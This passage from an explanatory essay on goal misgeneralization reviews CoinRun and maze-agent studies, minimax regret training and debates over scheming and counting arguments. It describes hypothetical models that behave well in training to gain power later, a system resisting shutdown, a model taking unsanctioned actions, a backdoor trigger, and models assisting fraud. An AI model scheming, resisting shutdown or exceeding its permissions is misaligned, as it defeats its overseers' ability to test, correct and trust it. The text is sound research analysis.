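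About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids of 16 × 16 values. In 11 of these grids, the strongest values followed the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested whether the network used these 11 grids by replacing their values with values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze, but this worked less well for squares far from the route to the upper right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more reliably than editing all 11 grids, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

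The network therefore represented the intended target, but the target only partly controlled the agent's behavior. This is a milder version of the Waterbirds failure, in which the readout gave the bird too little weight.

### Searching for the levels that reveal a wrong goal

Training on more varied levels is the obvious remedy, but a developer doesn't know which levels to add without knowing which wrong goal the agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training process that searches for those levels.

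Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one is no larger than the gap from the best average at which training stops. They do not prove that it is likely, which depends on what the network learns easily.

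Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets there:

regret(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here *V*(π, θ) is the average reward of agent π in level θ, and the maximum is over all possible agents π′. Minimax regret training minimizes an agent's largest regret across levels. The agent that always goes to the corner has a largest regret of 1, however rare the revealing levels are. Since an agent can see which level it is in, an ideal one has no regret in any level. An agent whose largest regret is within 0.02 of the ideal therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and so in every mix of levels it might meet later. Group DRO was used for a similar purpose on Waterbirds, but it needed someone to label the groups.

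Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried standard and regret-based training on three grid mazes. Standard training needed about 10 percent revealing levels to work in two of the mazes and 1 percent in the third. It continually drew new levels, so the agent could not have been memorizing the exceptions, as networks may have done on Waterbirds. Instead, rare levels contributed little to the average. The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on those. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all of them worked with 1 percent revealing levels, and some worked with fewer.

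Estimating regret is the weak point of this approach. The most reliable method worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels the researchers tested, but it used an algorithm that calculated the best possible reward exactly. Without one, the method has to use the best result so far in each level. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely got good results in revealing levels by chance, so the estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than standard training. When the original mix contained no revealing levels, training succeeded only if the method could create them by editing other levels.

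The guarantee holds only for situations that training can produce, and only if the reward is correct in the rare ones. Both conditions are easier to meet for an agent in a maze than for an assistant with access to email and the internet.

Armstrong and colleagues instead used images from the new CoinRun levels, without reward information. Their algorithm proposed two reward functions that fit the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. When a person chose the coin reward and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper explains little about how it finds the alternative rewards, so it is hard to judge whether it would work elsewhere.

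### From equal rewards to unwanted goals

The worry about more capable systems can be put as an argument in three steps:

1. Several goals earn the same reward in training.
2. Training selects among them by how fast the network learns each one, how much weight each requires, and how well each fits what the network already contains.
3. The selected goal shows itself only under new conditions, in which the system still has all its skills.

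An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that has lost its abilities and gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues mention, as an example, a system that prevents its operators from shutting it down.

The CoinRun results support all three steps for a small network. Moving right predicted the reward no better than the coin did, but it was more available. The argument does not imply that training will select the wrong goal. When 2 percent of the coins were moved, the same training method mostly produced agents that went to the coin, and in modular addition the same kinds of pressure led networks to the correct rule. The third step also has an exception when researchers can find a goal inside the network. But Mini and colleagues did this only by using mazes in which they had moved the cheese, so they too relied on new conditions.

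### Many drives or one goal

Researchers disagree about what kind of goal to expect in a very capable model. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the maze study, expect many situational drives. Their shard theory began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, says that reinforcement creates "shards," which influence decisions in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Those thoughts then influence decisions in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an Alignment Forum entry, applies the idea to trained agents and suggests that the shards of a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another.

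The maze agent's behavior is consistent with separate drives for separate contexts, since nearby cheese and the corner both seem to attract it. But it could make much the same choices with a single goal that values both, giving less weight to cheese that is farther away. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train away the attraction to the corner in small mazes and check whether it persists in large ones. If it does, the agent has separate drives.

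Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes the opposite possibility seriously. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), on which he was lead author, describes models that search internally for options that score well on an objective they represent explicitly. One planning procedure with one objective could replace many separate rules, much as the rule for addition replaces a list of sums. If such a model could also tell that it was in training, almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to scheme, meaning to behave well in training in order to gain power later.

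In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25 percent that a model would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. This estimate applies to a model that is already coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than humans, so we can infer little from it about whether training will produce one goal or many. Hubinger is also mainly concerned about later systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that most current language models seem to him "pretty well aligned."

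### Counting goals

One of Carlsmith's reasons for concern is a counting argument. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. In this sense, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training. He also discusses a simplicity argument, that a schemer can have a very simple goal because almost any goal will do.

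Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Because there are 19,999 possible sums, almost every function that gets the 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, yet networks do learn to add from such data. Training can also produce bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. The number of possible outcomes is therefore a poor guide to which one training will produce.

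Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network would have a separate goal that its other abilities serve. A network with an interchangeable goal would have to retain information that is useless for its current goal, and networks trained as a whole usually do better than ones assembled from reusable modules. They think an AI's "goal" is people's description of a collection of heuristics, each active in some contexts. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

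A goal can generalize badly even if it is only a description of behavior. "Moves right" describes what the CoinRun agent does, not its internal structure, and it correctly predicts where the agent goes when the coin is not at the right end of the level.

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defend counting the programs or weight settings that produce a function instead of the functions themselves. Simple functions have many more of these. Among computer programs of some fixed length, one that stores the 992 sums needs about 14,200 bits for them, while one with a rule for addition might use 300 and leave the rest free to take any value. Programs with the rule then outnumber programs with the list by a factor of about 2 to the power of 13,900. This count predicts that networks generalize, so the parody no longer works. Byrnes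 adds that this makes the counting argument and the simplicity argument the same. Scimeca and colleagues explained the preference for color with an argument of this kind.

Another participant asks what counting the possible rules adds once they are weighted by simplicity, and points to CoinRun. A vast number of strange rules fit a training set in which 2 percent of the coins are in random places, but the agent learned to go to the coin. Byrnes replies that a CoinRun agent can't scheme, and that an agent that could scheme would fetch the coin in every training level, whatever its goal. More training levels would then not select against a wrong goal, and minimax regret training would find no regret in any level that the agent recognized as training. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thinks this may matter very little.

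*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys." Whether such a reason exists depends on what training favors, which researchers can measure. Belrose and Pope mention that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. Tan and colleagues' model learned such a switch for its trigger string, but its training data explicitly contrasted inputs with and without the trigger, so the result does not show that a switch would develop without such data.

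### Are the failures consistent?

A model with one stable unwanted goal should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The study defines incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. Incoherence is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 when its errors cancel out on average.

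Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle the conclusion, because it groups questions by reasoning length, and longer reasoning could simply be a sign of harder questions. Comparing responses to the same question partly answers this objection, because the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, at similar accuracy.

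Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that approaches the minimum of a function step by step. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and they think it is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

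This conclusion depends on what "incoherence" means. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the technical definition differs from the ordinary one. Suppose each run either contains a failure, with probability *p*, or doesn't. The average error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is 1 − *p*. Any rare failure therefore counts as incoherent. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which gives an incoherence of 0.79, although its attack took several coordinated steps. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

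The study also provides only indirect evidence about misgeneralized goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks matched the intended ones fairly well, and they worry that bias would dominate in capable models if the objectives were badly specified. They also did not test situations in which two goals that agreed in training call for different behavior. In CoinRun, the agent failed consistently in such a situation, running through the permeable wall every time.

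### Is a patchwork of heuristics safer?

A plan to gain power must stay consistent over many steps and situations, and a model whose drives change with the context is less likely to carry one out. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory and co-wrote the study, considers accidents or misinformation more likely than a takeover by a single misaligned system. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* raises two doubts about how reassuring this is. Language models can play more goal-directed characters when prompted to, and high capability may make up for low coherence. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently, so a system with ten times the capability and a third of the coherence would still be more than three times as effective.

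An agent can also do harm competently without a long plan. The CoinRun agent's drive to move right was very simple, yet it directed all of the agent's skill toward the wrong place. Lynch and colleagues describe failures of recent models that include both assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. It is hard to explain both with one hidden goal, though different models may have failed for different reasons.

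A patchwork is harder to test than a single goal that isn't hidden. Moving the coin once was enough to suggest what the CoinRun agent would do in other levels. But if behavior depends on ten yes-or-no features of a situation, there are 1,024 combinations, and good behavior in one may reveal little about the rest. Even for the maze agent, predictions based on three distances were wrong in nearly 18 percent of mazes. Alignment training often has narrow effects, which suggests that developers of language models already face this problem.

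A scheming model would be harder still to test, because it would behave well whenever it recognized a test. Searching for high-regret situations is useful against a patchwork of heuristics, since developers can train away each failure they find. But the search might reveal no failures in a scheming model, and researchers would then need evidence from inside the network, like the evidence Mini and colleagues had for the cheese.
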